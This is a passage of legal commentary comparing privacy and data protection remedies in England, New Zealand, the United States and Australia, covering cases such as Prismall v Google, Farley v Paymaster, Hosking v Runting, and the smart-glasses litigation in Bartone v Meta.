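After *Lloyd*, lawyers looked for a claim that allowed damages for loss of control over information. The court in *Gulati* had awarded such damages for misuse of private information, and a case about medical records seemed the best way to try that claim.

In 2015 the Royal Free hospital trust in London passed records of about 1.6 million patients to DeepMind, Google's AI company. DeepMind used them in developing Streams, an app that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury. The app applied a fixed formula from the National Health Service and did not itself use AI. In 2017 the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, found that the hospital had broken the law. The patients received no compensation. Andrew Prismall, one of the patients, sued under data protection law but dropped that claim after *Lloyd*. He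 then sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of all 1.6 million.

To satisfy the "same interest" rule, Prismall could rely only on facts that were true of every patient. He could not rely on one patient's record mentioning HIV or an abortion, because another's might show only a visit for a minor injury. He also could not rely on anyone's distress. *Court of Appeal rejects class action claim for misuse of private information* (2024), from the lawyers' association UIA, notes that some patients had made their medical information public themselves. This left Prismall with the claim of the patient with the least to complain about, whom lawyers call the "lowest common denominator". That patient had a short and unremarkable record that DeepMind stored securely, and nothing more had happened to it.

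The High Court struck out the case in May 2023 because such a patient had no realistic prospect of proving a reasonable expectation of privacy or of winning more than trivial damages. The Court of Appeal agreed in December 2024. It said that claims of this kind are "always going to be very difficult to bring" because what a person can reasonably expect depends on her own circumstances, according to the law firm BCLP's *Court of Appeal considers the test for CPR 19.8 representative actions* (2025).

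The judges accepted that medical information is usually private, and most patients would probably say their hospital records are private whatever is in them. But the representative rule requires the claim to succeed for everyone it represents. The more people a company affects, the more likely it is that one of them has almost nothing to complain about, which weakens the claim for all of them.

Prismall could have sued on behalf of a smaller group, such as patients whose records mentioned HIV. Someone would then have had to read the records to identify its members, and the total damages would have been less attractive to a funder. A claim that an AI company trained a model on millions of people's photographs would have the same difficulty, since some of the pictures would be holiday photos their owners had posted publicly.

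Barristers at 5 Essex Chambers wrote in *End of the road for representative information law claims* (2025) that *Prismall* "likely marks the end of the road" for representative claims about information. The claimants' law firm Hausfeld argues in its *Prismall v Google* that the representative rule is too inflexible for mass data protection claims, and wants Parliament to reconsider extending the competition regime to them. Hausfeld would profit from that change, but it is right about the rule. Lord Leggatt remarked that digital technology makes mass harm easier to cause, but he still could not make the rule fit such claims.

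### *Farley*: how small can a claim be?

An individual can sue over a data breach, but whether the harm must be serious is currently disputed. In 2019 a pensions administrator, Paymaster, posted the annual statements of more than 750 current and former Sussex police officers to old addresses. The statements included their dates of birth, national insurance numbers and salaries. Hundreds of officers sued, and most eventually sought £1,250 each.

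The High Court dismissed all but 14 of the claims in 2024, because only those claimants could show that someone might have opened the envelope. Mr Justice Nicklin called the rest a near miss. The other 432 claimants appealed under data protection law alone, and won most of the argument in the Court of Appeal in *Farley v Paymaster* (2025). Lord Justice Warby held that sending the statements to the wrong address could break the law even if nobody read them. He also held that data protection law, unlike the tort of misuse of private information, has no threshold of seriousness. The EU's Court of Justice had said the same about data protection law in *Österreichische Post* and later cases. English courts no longer have to follow such rulings, but Parliament had kept the same words after Brexit and he saw no good reason to read them differently.

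The officers still have to prove damage. An officer can recover for fear that criminals will misuse his data only if the fear was "objectively well-founded" given what he knew or should have known at the time. Warby made it fairly clear that many officers would fail. He thought it unlikely that a stranger would open an envelope marked private, and still less likely that the stranger would be a criminal. Only 37 of those affected had accepted free fraud protection, and nobody had found any misuse in almost six years. But some officers had particular reasons to worry. One officer's statement had gone to a house owned by the parents of his former partner, with whom he had fallen out over money.

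In practice, therefore, the two tests might reject many of the same claims, but a threshold of seriousness would take much less work to apply, because a judge could dismiss hundreds of similar claims at once. Deciding whether each officer's fear was well-founded requires reading his statement of case, and in *Farley* those statements ran to 2,696 pages. Paymaster's lawyers also argued that police officers who deal with dangerous people could not really be distressed by a misaddressed pension forecast. Warby refused to assume that the officers were lying without hearing from them.

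Paymaster appealed, and the Supreme Court heard the case on 7 and 8 October 2026, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Michael Farley and 431 others v Paymaster (1836) Limited*. Its judgment is pending. Businesses fear a "raft" of trivial claims if the officers win, Harris-Davison (2026) reports in *Businesses could face flood of 'trivial' compensation claims over GDPR worries*. Some lawyers think the ruling could make mass claims possible again, according to Law360's *Justices To Test Damages Threshold In Data Privacy Claims*. The ruling could make group actions more attractive, but the appeal is not about the "same interest" rule, so claimants would still have to join one by one.

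### Who can afford to sue

English courts usually order the loser to pay most of the winner's legal costs. This encourages people with strong and valuable claims, because the defendant will pay most of their costs if they win. It deters everyone else, because a person who sues Google and loses may owe more than her house is worth.

A dispute worth up to £10,000, however, normally goes to the small claims track of the County Court, where each side bears nearly all of its own legal costs. A claimant who wins £500 there cannot recover her solicitor's fees from the company, so hardly any solicitor will take the case and she has to argue it herself. Awards can be even smaller. In *Driver v Crown Prosecution Service* (2022), a man who proved a data breach at a High Court trial received £250.

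Lawyers have therefore had good reason to keep small claims out of that track. In *Campbell*, the claimant won £3,500 in damages, and her lawyers claimed more than £1 million in costs from the newspaper, partly because they could charge a success fee, a bonus for agreeing to be paid only if she won. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2011 that making the newspaper pay the bonus violated its freedom of expression. Since 2019 claimants in privacy cases have had to pay any success fee themselves, usually out of their damages, so a lawyer can no longer expect much of a bonus from a small award.

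Claimants suing for misuse of private information kept one advantage over those suing under data protection law. If they win, they can still recover the premium for insurance against losing. After hackers stole customers' data from the electronics retailer DSG, Darren Warren sued for £5,000 on both grounds. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021) the judge struck out the misuse claim, because the hackers had misused the information and DSG had only failed to protect it. Warren could still sue for breach of DSG's data security duties, but he could not recover his premium even if he won. That ruling made many data breach claims too expensive to bring.

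In *Farley* the judges agreed that the officers' claims would have suited the small claims track if they had not raised new points of law. Most were asking for only £1,250, although 42 also claimed for a medical condition that they said the breach had made worse. Warby called the figures for their lawyers' costs "certainly very large", but held that judges should deal with excessive costs by refusing to award them rather than by throwing out the claims.

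People with large individual claims, like the hacked celebrities, can therefore sue, and so can groups large enough to share the legal costs. In December 2026 the High Court was hearing a claim over a 2023 cyberattack that exposed data held by the payroll company Zellis. Crane (2026), in *Group data breach trial underway in High Court*, reports that 12 sample claimants were giving evidence so the court could decide common questions without hearing from everyone.

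Under the UK GDPR, a campaign group can also sue for people who authorise it to, if it is a non-profit body that works on data protection. The first such claim to reach a judge was *Good Law Project Ltd v Reform UK Party Ltd* (2026), in the High Court. Before the 2024 election the Good Law Project, a campaigning organisation, built an online tool that 1,746 people used to ask the political party Reform UK what data it held on them and to tell it to stop using the data. The party answered late and said it had no record of them. The Good Law Project is suing for 51 of these people. Reform called the claim politically motivated and asked the judge to dismiss it. He refused, because a political motive does not make a claim to enforce people's rights improper.

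This route could suit a case against an AI company, since a campaign group may care more about a ruling than about the money. But the group can sue only for people who have signed up. In 2021 the government decided not to adopt another GDPR option, which would let such groups bring claims without anyone's instructions.

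## New Zealand: two privacy torts and very few claims

New Zealand's judges inherited English common law but have borrowed more from American law on privacy. They recognise two of Prosser's four torts, publication and intrusion, and for both they have adopted the "highly offensive" test that English judges rejected in *Campbell*. The publication tort grew out of a claim against a magazine, at a time when Parliament had deliberately exempted the news media from the country's data protection law. The judges therefore had to argue directly about whether a tort may cover what a statute leaves out.

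### Photographs of the Hosking twins

In December 2002 the magazine *New Idea!* was preparing a Christmas article about the broadcaster Mike Hosking, who had recently separated from his wife Marie. It commissioned Simon Runting to photograph their 18-month-old twins. He photographed the twins on an Auckland shopping street while Marie pushed them in a stroller, without her noticing. The Hoskings had talked to magazines about the pregnancy, but after the birth they had refused all interviews and photographs of the children. They asked the court to stop Runting and the publisher from photographing the twins, or printing the pictures, until the girls turned 18.

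The Hoskings lost in the High Court, where the judge thought that only Parliament should fill gaps in privacy law. In *Michael Noel James Hosking and Marie Angela Hosking v Simon Runting* (2004), all five judges of the Court of Appeal of New Zealand also ruled against them, because the photographs showed nothing that a passer-by could not have seen. But three of the five used the case to recognise the publication tort.

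Two of those three judges set out a test that requires facts in which the claimant has a reasonable expectation of privacy, and publicity that an objective reasonable person would find highly offensive. They wanted to keep out trivial complaints, such as one about a neighbour learning that somebody's spouse has a cold. The publisher has a defence if the information is of legitimate public concern, which means more than curiosity. Damages are the usual remedy, and a judge will stop a publication in advance only on compelling evidence. The third judge, Justice Tipping, preferred to treat offensiveness as part of the question about reasonable expectations, and would have required "substantial" rather than high offence.

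### Had Parliament already decided?

Justice Keith, one of the two dissenters, argued that Parliament had repeatedly considered privacy and chosen limited rules each time. It deliberately left privacy out of the Bill of Rights Act 1990 because the boundaries of such a right would be uncertain and contentious. The Privacy Act 1993 contained principles for handling personal information, but individuals could not enforce them in the ordinary courts, and the news media were exempt. Broadcasters had to respect privacy, but Parliament had ruled out civil liability if they failed. It left newspapers and magazines to regulate themselves. Keith accepted that these statutes did not absolutely exclude a tort but thought they weighed strongly against one.

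He also thought nobody had shown a need for the tort. New Zealand's Bill of Rights allows limits on free expression only if they are "demonstrably justified", and American experience suggested to him that the tort achieved little. He cited the law professor Diane Zimmerman, who in 1983 had found fewer than 18 American cases in which a claimant won damages or at least got past the early stages. The tort could still frighten publishers even if it rarely helped claimants. Justice Anderson agreed with him and objected to making people liable for publishing the truth.

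The majority thought privacy had been left out of the Bill of Rights because it was hard to define, not because Parliament had rejected it. They considered the existing statutes too specific and limited to be a complete code. The Law Commission, the official law reform body, had also said that a judge-made tort and statutory protections could develop side by side. The majority agreed, however, that a broad tort of invasion of privacy would be a matter for Parliament. Tipping added that Parliament must say so clearly if it wants to keep the courts out of a field. He thought it would be strange if the Privacy Act could stop a hospital from confirming that someone's friend was a patient while the common law could do nothing about far worse invasions.

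Tipping's rule helps anyone suing over an exempt use of AI, because the defendant must find a clear statement that Parliament wanted the courts to stay out. Keith's strongest point was that Parliament had deliberately exempted the media. But the Privacy Act normally requires an organisation to collect information from the person it concerns, and journalists could hardly work under that rule. Parliament could sensibly have exempted them from such duties without intending to let them humiliate people.

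### *C v Holland*: intrusion without publication

A woman known in court as C lived with her boyfriend in a house that he owned jointly with a builder named Holland. Holland hid a camera in the roof space above the bathroom and recorded two clips of her in the shower, which her boyfriend later found. Holland pleaded guilty to making an intimate visual recording, and the criminal court ordered him to pay her NZ$1,000. When she sued him for damages, she could not rely on the publication tort, because there was no evidence that Holland had shown the clips to anyone.

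In *Hosking* the judges had left open whether New Zealand should have an intrusion tort as well. Holland's lawyer argued that privacy was too vague for judges to enforce, that Parliament should decide, and that existing law was enough. Justice Whata rejected all three arguments in 2012. As Tomlinson (2012), in *Case Law, New Zealand, C v Holland*, reports, he reasoned that criminal law and other statutes already protected people from prying and that a second tort was a logical extension of the first. He also found gaps in the existing protection. A claimant must show:

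- an intentional and unauthorised intrusion
- into seclusion, meaning "intimate personal activity, space or affairs"
- that infringes a reasonable expectation of privacy
- and that a reasonable person would find highly offensive.

The intruder must have acted deliberately, according to *C v Holland* by the barristers' chambers 5RB. A manufacturer would therefore probably not be liable if its voice assistant started recording a couple's bedroom by mistake. Whata kept the highly offensive test to set a clear boundary where privacy conflicts with other freedoms and to keep out unduly sensitive claimants. Tomlinson, an English barrister, thinks C would have won in England without an intrusion tort, because making and keeping the recording would already be misuse of private information there.

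Parliament would probably have taken a long time to address the matter. The Law Commission had already recommended that the courts develop the publication tort, according to Thomson Reuters' *Privacy Law*. It had also recommended a statute on surveillance devices with its own civil remedies, but Parliament has not enacted it.

The scope of the intrusion tort is still uncertain, mainly because of the word "affairs", which could cover snooping in records as well as watching people. Earlier in 2012, Ontario's Court of Appeal had recognised a similar tort in *Jones v Tsige*, where a bank employee looked up another woman's accounts at least 174 times. *A Conceptual Framework for the New Zealand Tort of Intrusion* (Moreham, 2016) proposes centring the tort on unwarranted listening, watching or recording of private activities. On that approach, using software to infer from someone's shopping that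 she is ill would probably not be intrusion, because nobody has watched or listened to her. On a wide reading of "affairs", it might be. *Towards a Singular Tort of Privacy* makes the more radical proposal of merging the two torts so that the law can deal better with new threats.

New Zealand courts have decided few privacy claims. In 2019 the High Court ruled for David Henderson, a company director whose personal information a liquidator had seized. *Seizure of a director's personal information by a liquidator* (2019) describes this as the first successful privacy case since 2012.

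### The Peters leak

Winston Peters, a former Deputy Prime Minister, received a state pension at the rate for single people for seven years although he lived with his partner. The application form was confusing, and the ministry accepted that he had not meant to mislead anyone. In 2017 he repaid nearly NZ$18,000. Two senior officials confidentially briefed their ministers, who were his political opponents, under a convention that ministers should face "no surprises". A few weeks before the general election, an anonymous caller told several journalists about the overpayment. Peters sued the ministry, the officials and the ministers.

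Peters lost, but the Court of Appeal's decision in *Peters v Attorney-General* (2021) clarified the law in ways that help other claimants. The judges treated both torts as established and called the leak a serious invasion of privacy. They also declined to follow the American rule that publicity means telling the public at large. Telling a small group can be enough, and arguably so can telling one person, such as by showing someone an intimate photograph of a former partner. This could matter a great deal in claims against companies, which are more likely to pass data to a supplier or an advertiser than to publish it. The recipient's legitimate interest in the information may be a defence.

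The judges doubted the highly offensive test but did not abolish it. The *Hosking* majority had relied partly on the English Court of Appeal's ruling in *Campbell*, which the House of Lords reversed about two months later. *Abandoning The "High Offensiveness" Privacy Test* (Moreham, 2018) argues that the test is uncertain and unpredictable, and that judges should ask only what privacy a person could reasonably expect. New Zealand's Court of Appeal thought Moreham had made "a strong case", but wanted to wait for a claim whose outcome depended on the test, because widening the tort restricts free speech. Peters then applied to the Supreme Court of New Zealand (2021) to overturn the test as too narrow. The Supreme Court has still not ruled on whether the test is right.

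His claim failed for other reasons. He could not reasonably expect officials to keep the matter from their own ministers, and a statute protects public servants who act in good faith. He also could not prove who was responsible for the leak. He argued that it must have come from the ministry, which had the information first, but by then people in other government offices knew too, and somebody might have overheard a conversation. The judges said that a claimant need not name the individual leaker if only one organisation held the information, because a court could then infer that the leak came from there. That inference would be of little help to someone whose data has passed between an AI developer, a cloud provider and several contractors. The High Court judge had said he would have awarded NZ$75,000 to NZ$100,000 against the leaker, according to the law firm Chapman Tripp's *Winston loses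 invasion of privacy claim*.

Peters's lawyer also argued that people can reasonably expect organisations to obey the Privacy Act, so a disclosure that breaks it should be a tort. The judges rejected this argument because such a tort would bypass the complaints procedure that Parliament designed. A New Zealand court may therefore add a narrow tort alongside the statute, but it will not use tort law to enforce the statute.

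### The complaint route and the biometric code

Peters could instead have complained to the Privacy Commissioner for free. Under the Privacy Act 2020, which replaced the 1993 act, the Commissioner investigates complaints and tries to settle them. If that fails, the Commissioner can refer the case to the Director of Human Rights Proceedings, a public official who can take it to the Human Rights Review Tribunal. The complainant can also go to the Tribunal directly once the Commissioner has dealt with the complaint, and a representative can bring a claim for a class. The Tribunal can order an organisation to stop the breach and award up to NZ$350,000. The complainant has to show harm, such as a loss or "significant" humiliation, but the breach need not be highly offensive.

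This is an easier route than a tort claim, and it probably diverts many cases that judges could use to develop the torts. According to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, there are few rulings even on the Act, because the Commissioner acts as a gatekeeper and aims for settlements. One exception was a 2024 High Court decision about abuse survivors' data. The Commissioner cannot fine a company for breaking the Act's principles, so a company that settles a few complaints faces little further risk.

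New Zealand has no AI statute, and the government's 2025 AI strategy relies on existing laws. The Commissioner's Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025 partly makes up for this. Before using face recognition, an organisation must show that it is necessary, effective and proportionate, according to Equal Justice Project's *Your Face, Their Data*. The code also restricts the use of biometric data to infer characteristics such as a person's health or mood. A breach of the code counts as a breach of the Act, so the same complaint route applies. A separate amendment to the Act requires organisations to notify people whose information they collect indirectly, for instance from a data broker, which should help some people find out that they have something to complain about.

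Deleting a scan immediately does not avoid these rules. In February 2026 an Australian tribunal held that the hardware chain Bunnings had collected shoppers' data even when its system processed the data only for a moment. *When A Millisecond Matters*, by the law firm Buddle Findlay, applies the same reasoning to New Zealand's Act and code.

Organisations can still scan everyone and comply with the Act. For six months the supermarket chain Foodstuffs North Island used face recognition to spot people it had banned, and in June 2025 the Commissioner found that the trial had complied. Panichi and Sinha (2025) suggest in *The mixed privacy legacy of New Zealand's facial-recognition green light* that this might prove a Pyrrhic victory for retailers because significant legal hurdles remained. Dentons' *Deploying facial recognition technology (FRT) in New Zealand* (2025) calls the finding an "amber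 light". During the trial, staff in Rotorua mistook an innocent shopper for a thief and told her to leave, which Foodstuffs blamed on human error. Someone in her position could complain that the shop had used inaccurate information about her, and the Commissioner's view of the trial as a whole would not bind the Tribunal.

No New Zealand judgment from 2024 to 2026 appears to apply either privacy tort to a biometric or automated system. After hackers took data from the neighbourhood website Neighbourly, its owner obtained orders against them, but the High Court of New Zealand based those orders on breach of confidence in *Neighbourly Ltd v Unknown Defendants* (2026). In a separate case, a man sued over police helicopter flights above his homes. The Supreme Court of New Zealand (2025) recorded that the Court of Appeal had found all his claims untenable, including those in tort and under the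 Privacy Act.

If a biometric case does arrive, a judge might draw on tikanga, the body of Māori custom and law that New Zealand courts can use in developing the common law. Whata (2026), in *Sir Bruce Slane Memorial Speech*, suggests that tapu, which concerns what is sacred or restricted, could help courts decide what privacy should protect and from what. He does not say that tapu automatically creates enforceable rights. The head is especially tapu, which could give a judge a reason to protect a scan of someone's face even though everyone in the shop can see that face.

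### Injuries that nobody can sue over

Most physical injuries caused by AI will never become damages claims in New Zealand. Since 1974 a public scheme has compensated people for accidental injuries regardless of fault, and in return the law bars them from suing for damages over any injury the scheme covers. The Accident Compensation Corporation pays for treatment and up to 80% of lost earnings, and sometimes adds a lump sum for permanent impairment. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car does not need to prove a defect, which is the hardest part of such a claim in Europe. But she gets nothing for ordinary pain and suffering, no court orders the manufacturer to hand over its test records, and an overseas developer may pay nothing.

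She can still claim exemplary damages, which punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. In *Couch v Attorney-General* (2010), the Supreme Court limited exemplary damages in negligence cases to defendants who knew of the risk and deliberately ran it. A developer that had only failed to test its product properly would not have to pay them.

The scheme covers mental injury only in certain cases, such as when it results from a physical injury, a sexual crime or a traumatic event at work. A man who develops psychosis after months of talking to a chatbot, without any physical injury, can therefore probably sue for negligence if he has a recognised psychiatric illness. If he then injures himself, the bar on suing probably applies to the physical injury. The scheme also withholds most payments for suicide unless a covered mental injury led to the death, so a bereaved family could have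 neither compensation nor a claim. The bar does not usually block claims under the privacy torts, since the scheme does not cover humiliation and distress.

The bar applies only in New Zealand's courts, so an injured person could try suing an American developer in the United States. People affected by a 1995 Ansett New Zealand plane crash tried this by suing the American makers of equipment on the plane, including the system that should have warned the pilots they were too close to the ground. In *Lueck v. Sundstrand* (2001) the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their case. It held that New Zealand was an adequate place to seek a remedy, even though they could not sue there, because the scheme would compensate them. Ninth Circuit rulings bind the federal courts in California, where OpenAI, Google and Meta have their headquarters.

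## Smart glasses: one exempt recording under three legal systems

Data protection law mostly doesn't restrict a man who films strangers with smart glasses for his own amusement. In New Zealand and the UK, he can usually rely on a personal-use exemption, and most American states have no data protection law that would apply to him. Whether the people he films have any legal recourse depends largely on the privacy torts, under which the same clip can lead to different results in the three countries. The company that made his glasses has no such exemption, but it may never have received the clip.

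### What the glasses record and who receives it

Ray-Ban Meta glasses, the best-known smart glasses, look like ordinary glasses but contain a small camera, microphones and speakers. The wearer can take photos and videos, livestream to Facebook or Instagram, or say "Hey Meta" and ask an AI assistant about whatever is in view. Clarkson Law Firm, which is suing Meta, says the company sold about seven million pairs of its AI glasses in 2025 (*Major Class Action Lawsuit Filed Against Meta Over Smart AI Glasses*, 2026).

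Doughty Street Chambers' *Through the looking glass*, by a London barrister, summarizes Meta's privacy notice. Photos and videos may stay on the glasses until the wearer uploads them to the app. Meta may collect them if he turns on cloud processing, uploads them to one of its services, or asks the assistant about what he sees. Voice recordings can include background sound and audio from when the assistant started by mistake, and in some circumstances human reviewers and outside contractors handle the material. A woman in the background of a clip cannot know whether it is still on the wearer's phone or being reviewed by a contractor abroad.

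A small light on the frame is supposed to warn people that the glasses are recording. The BBC found online videos explaining how to cover or disable it, and none of the women it interviewed had noticed the light, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Smart Glasses and Privacy* (2026). In a joint review in June 2026, the G7 data protection authorities reported that some regulators doubt whether such lights give enough notice, because nobody has tested them comprehensively in the field.

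### Where the personal-use exemption ends

In August 2026 New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, said that individuals who use smart glasses in a personal capacity "will generally not be in breach of the Privacy Act". This exception ends if the filming is highly offensive, which he said can depend on factors including how the wearer filmed, how sensitive the information is and how vulnerable the person filmed is. Disabling the warning light could make the filming more offensive. He suggested that wearers ask themselves whether somebody watching them would find it creepy.

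Webster agrees that the legal framework should be looked at. Commentators have asked whether Parliament should narrow the exception for individuals, and whether the rules do enough to make manufacturers build privacy into their products. Webster also asked people not to call every wearer creepy, since blind people use the glasses to get descriptions of their surroundings.

The UK's household exemption depends on the kind of activity, not how offensive it is. The EU court's pre-Brexit ruling in *Ryneš* concerned home cameras that also film the street. Lawyers don't apply it literally to glasses, which would bring every holiday video shot on a public beach under data protection law. *Forget a Ban*, by the London law firm Edwin Coe, treats a family holiday video as exempt and takes the exemption to end when the recording goes beyond the wearer's private or family life. The G7 authorities say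 the exemption will generally not apply to recordings that the wearer posts publicly.

The unclear case is a man who films strangers and keeps the clips. A judge would probably deny him the exemption, even if he said he shared the clips with nobody, because running strangers' faces through recognition software looks much more like the surveillance in *Ryneš* than like a family album.

### A stranger in a café

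Suppose that a man wearing AI glasses covertly films a woman in a café, and an AI tool finds her name from her face. He might keep the result to himself or post the clip online with her name. Or he might film her in a changing room. The table gives her most obvious tort claim against him in each case and the claim's main weakness.

| | United States | England | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept private | Intrusion tort; she was in public view | Misuse of private information; having coffee may not be private | Intrusion tort; having coffee is not an intimate activity |
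| Posted online | Publication tort; the clip may reveal no private fact | Misuse of private information; his freedom of expression may outweigh her privacy | Publication tort; the clip may reveal no private fact |
| Changing room | Intrusion tort; she has to prove that he filmed her | Misuse of private information; same problem of proof | Intrusion tort; same problem of proof |

If he keeps the clip, she will probably lose on these torts in all three countries, assuming she ever finds out. An American judge would probably say that he recorded only what anyone in the café could see, and looking up a name in public sources is not normally an intrusion either. Her case is slightly stronger in England. In *Wood v Commissioner of Police* (2009), about police who photographed a campaigner as he left a company meeting, the Court of Appeal accepted that taking a photograph in a public place would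 not ordinarily engage the right to private life. It did in this case, partly because the campaigner did not know why the police wanted the pictures and they might keep and use them. The woman in the café can likewise argue that the man singled her out and attached a name to her face.

She may do better with other laws. The glasses also record sound, so if she was talking quietly to a friend in a Californian café, she could claim $5,000 under the state's 1967 eavesdropping act. She would have to show that the conversation was confidential, which is hard if people at the next table could hear it. In Illinois she could claim $1,000 or $5,000 under BIPA for the face scan. In England, if the man falls outside the household exemption, she can sue under data protection law without showing that what he recorded was private. Software that identifies someone by her face processes biometric data, which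 usually requires her explicit consent. But she might win only a few hundred pounds.

A woman filmed in New Zealand is less likely to have a second route to a remedy. If the man filmed for personal purposes, her complaint to the Commissioner can succeed only if he acted in a highly offensive way. The intrusion tort has the same requirement, so if she can't meet it, both the complaint and the tort claim fail. In England the exemption and the tort have different limits, so she can fail under one law and succeed under the other.

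Once he posts the clip, England is clearly the best of the three legal systems for her. In *Weller v Associated Newspapers* (2015), the Court of Appeal upheld £10,000 in damages for three children of the musician Paul Weller, after a newspaper's website named them and published pictures of them on a family outing in public. An adult has a weaker claim, but being named counts in her favour, as would any distress visible in the clip. She could add a data protection claim, though he might argue that he was doing journalism. She could also ask for an injunction, which the Supreme Court held in *PJS v News Group Newspapers* (2016) can still serve a purpose after a story has spread online.

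In the United States, neither her face nor her name is a private fact, and the First Amendment protects much of what people post. If he uses the clip to advertise a course on dating, she may have a claim for appropriation, for which California sets minimum damages of $750. A 1996 federal statute protects the platform from most claims over its users' posts. New Zealand's leading case is also against her, because the Hoskings lost their claim over photographs of their twins on a public street. Under a separate statute on harmful digital communications, a judge there can order someone to take a post down but cannot award damages.

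A woman who has been covertly filmed has to know who filmed her before she can sue him. The BBC reported in May 2026 that a woman it called Alice had been covertly filmed in a London shopping centre and the video had ended up online. When she asked for it to be removed, she was told that this was available as a "paid service". Police opened an investigation but did not have enough information to continue. An English court can order a platform to identify an anonymous user, but the claimant has to show that the order is necessary and that the platform was more than a mere witness to the wrong. She therefore has to pay for one set of legal proceedings before starting another.

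In the changing room, the law favours her in all three systems. Filming her there is highly offensive by any standard, so the exception in New Zealand's Privacy Act does not protect the man. *C v Holland* involved similar facts, a hidden camera above a shower. She has a claim even if he never shared the film, but she could recover far more if he did. In *FGX v Gaunt* (2023), an English judge awarded about £97,000 to a woman whose partner had secretly filmed her naked and posted images on a pornographic website. In 2016 a Nashville jury awarded the sports broadcaster Erin Andrews $55 million after a man filmed her through the peephole of her hotel room and put the video online. The jury assigned 49% of the fault to the hotel's owner and operator. The business that runs the changing room may also be worth suing if it was careless, and unlike the man it probably has insurance.

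### *Bartone v. Meta* and the people who never bought the glasses

Meta cannot use the personal-use exemption. In England, if the man in the café asks Meta's assistant about the woman, Meta needs a lawful basis for handling her image, and it also needs proper grounds for reusing the clip to train AI. But after *Lloyd* and *Prismall*, the millions of people in the background of such clips would find it very hard to sue together, and few would sue alone for a small award.

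The main American test is *Bartone v. Meta*. In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers, *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten*, reported that workers at Sama, a contractor in Nairobi, were labelling clips from the glasses to train Meta's AI. The workers said they had seen footage of people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. One described a man who left his glasses on a bedside table, where they filmed his wife changing her clothes.

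On 4 March Gina Bartone of New Jersey and Mateo Canu of California sued Meta and the eyewear company Luxottica in federal court in San Francisco, mainly over advertising. Meta had sold the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you", and the plaintiffs argued that buyers had paid too much because the glasses did not live up to that description. If this conventional consumer claim succeeds, the money will go to the people who bought the glasses, not to the people they filmed. By 26 March, Clarkson Law Firm's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) had 19 named plaintiffs and further claims for users whose private moments Meta had allegedly intercepted.

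The plaintiffs amended the complaint again on 31 August to add bystanders. *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026) quotes their argument that even someone who notices the glasses and agrees to the filming "cannot have consented to the mass amalgamation of their data". Meta told Hong that it disagrees with the allegations and will fight them. It said that, like many other companies, it may review data from people who use Meta AI, and that it filters the data to help remove identifying information.

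Meta can also use its terms as a defence against buyers. Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that in September 2026 a federal judge in California threw out a suit accusing Meta of capturing Facebook users' voiceprints, because the plaintiff had agreed to the use of his data when he opened his account. That defence does not work against bystanders, but The News International's *Meta glasses lawsuit now covers people who never wore them* (2026) notes that courts have historically been cautious about privacy claims from people who never bought or used the product.

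The bystanders will also have to show that Meta received footage of them, a difficulty shared by people who walk past Nest cameras. Their claims then depend heavily on where they were filmed. A man filmed in a café will have trouble showing the seclusion that the intrusion tort usually requires, but the woman in the bedroom was clearly secluded. Her husband probably isn't liable, since he left the glasses running by accident. Meta chose to send such footage to reviewers, so she may have a better claim against the company than against him.

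Other lawyers rely on eavesdropping law. Wolf Popper's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), in a parallel case, cites the federal Wiretap Act and California's 1967 act. The federal act normally allows a recording if one party consents, so a wearer who records his own conversation with a stranger may need only his own consent. Under the California act, he would need the stranger's consent too. *New Meta smart glasses class action could test where privacy claims land* (Sellers, 2026) describes a 230-page complaint over the glasses that combines wiretap claims with the theory that the product is defective. It also reports that insurers are narrowing their cover for data gathering and generative AI.

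By October, *Bartone* was a consolidated suit with a proposed class of bystanders (Law360, *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders*). No judge appears to have ruled on whether the bystanders' claims can proceed. Another proposed class action in October alleged that the glasses record conversations without the trigger words (Law360, *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*). The Texas attorney general is also investigating the glasses (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Glasses Create Biometric Gray Area for Privacy Enforcers*, 2026).

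### Australia's tort against individuals

Australia's statutory privacy tort, in force since 10 June 2025, comes closest to the claim that the woman in the café needs, because it covers the private wearers whom the Privacy Act leaves out. According to Mondaq, the tort requires that the defendant intentionally or recklessly intruded on her seclusion or misused information about her, that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy, that the invasion was serious, and that the public interest in her privacy outweighs any competing public interest. She does not have to prove damage. A judge can award damages, generally up to about A$478,550 for distress and similar harm, or order an injunction or an apology.

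The statute counts collecting or using information about someone as misuse, so it covers the face search more directly than the older torts do. But Martina Vladimirova, a privacy specialist who teaches law at Monash University, told Information Age that "the bar is very high" and that expecting privacy in widely photographed public places "is not realistic at the moment". She is probably right about the clip that the man keeps. The outcome is less certain for the version he posts with the woman's name, because the statute lets a judge consider the technology he used and his purpose, and covert glasses and a face search should count against him on both.

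Judges have said little about any of this so far. The first published decision, *Kurraba Group v Williams* in October 2025, did not involve AI. A Sydney property company and its chief executive, Nicholas Smith, accused a man of a campaign of extortion that included publishing Smith's wedding photos online, according to Thomson Geer's *Privacy law in action* (2025). Judge Judith Gibson granted an urgent temporary injunction. She found a serious question to be tried on the privacy claim, a much lower standard than winning at trial, partly because people intend wedding photos to be "as private as possible", as Leder, Austin and colleagues report. In mid-2026 Leder and Ferrali still thought it unsettled how serious an invasion must be, and expected Australian judges to look to English cases. A Victorian court had earlier awarded A$30,000 for invasion of privacy at common law to a woman whose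 estranged father had talked about her to the media, which gives some idea of what a claim might be worth, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Victorian Court Recognises Invasion of Privacy as Actionable Right*.

The tort itself exempts professional journalists' work, intelligence agencies, much of what the police do, and public authorities acting in good faith, so it cannot make up for the security and policing exemptions in other laws. It also cannot be used to sue anyone under 18. If a seventeen-year-old with smart glasses films a classmate in a changing room, the classmate can go to the police but cannot sue under the new tort.

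## Police facial recognition: suing the state where regulators stand back

Australia's privacy tort leaves out much of what the police do, and BIPA doesn't apply to them. The EU's AI Act at least limits when police can scan faces in public. Britain and many American states have no statute on police facial recognition.

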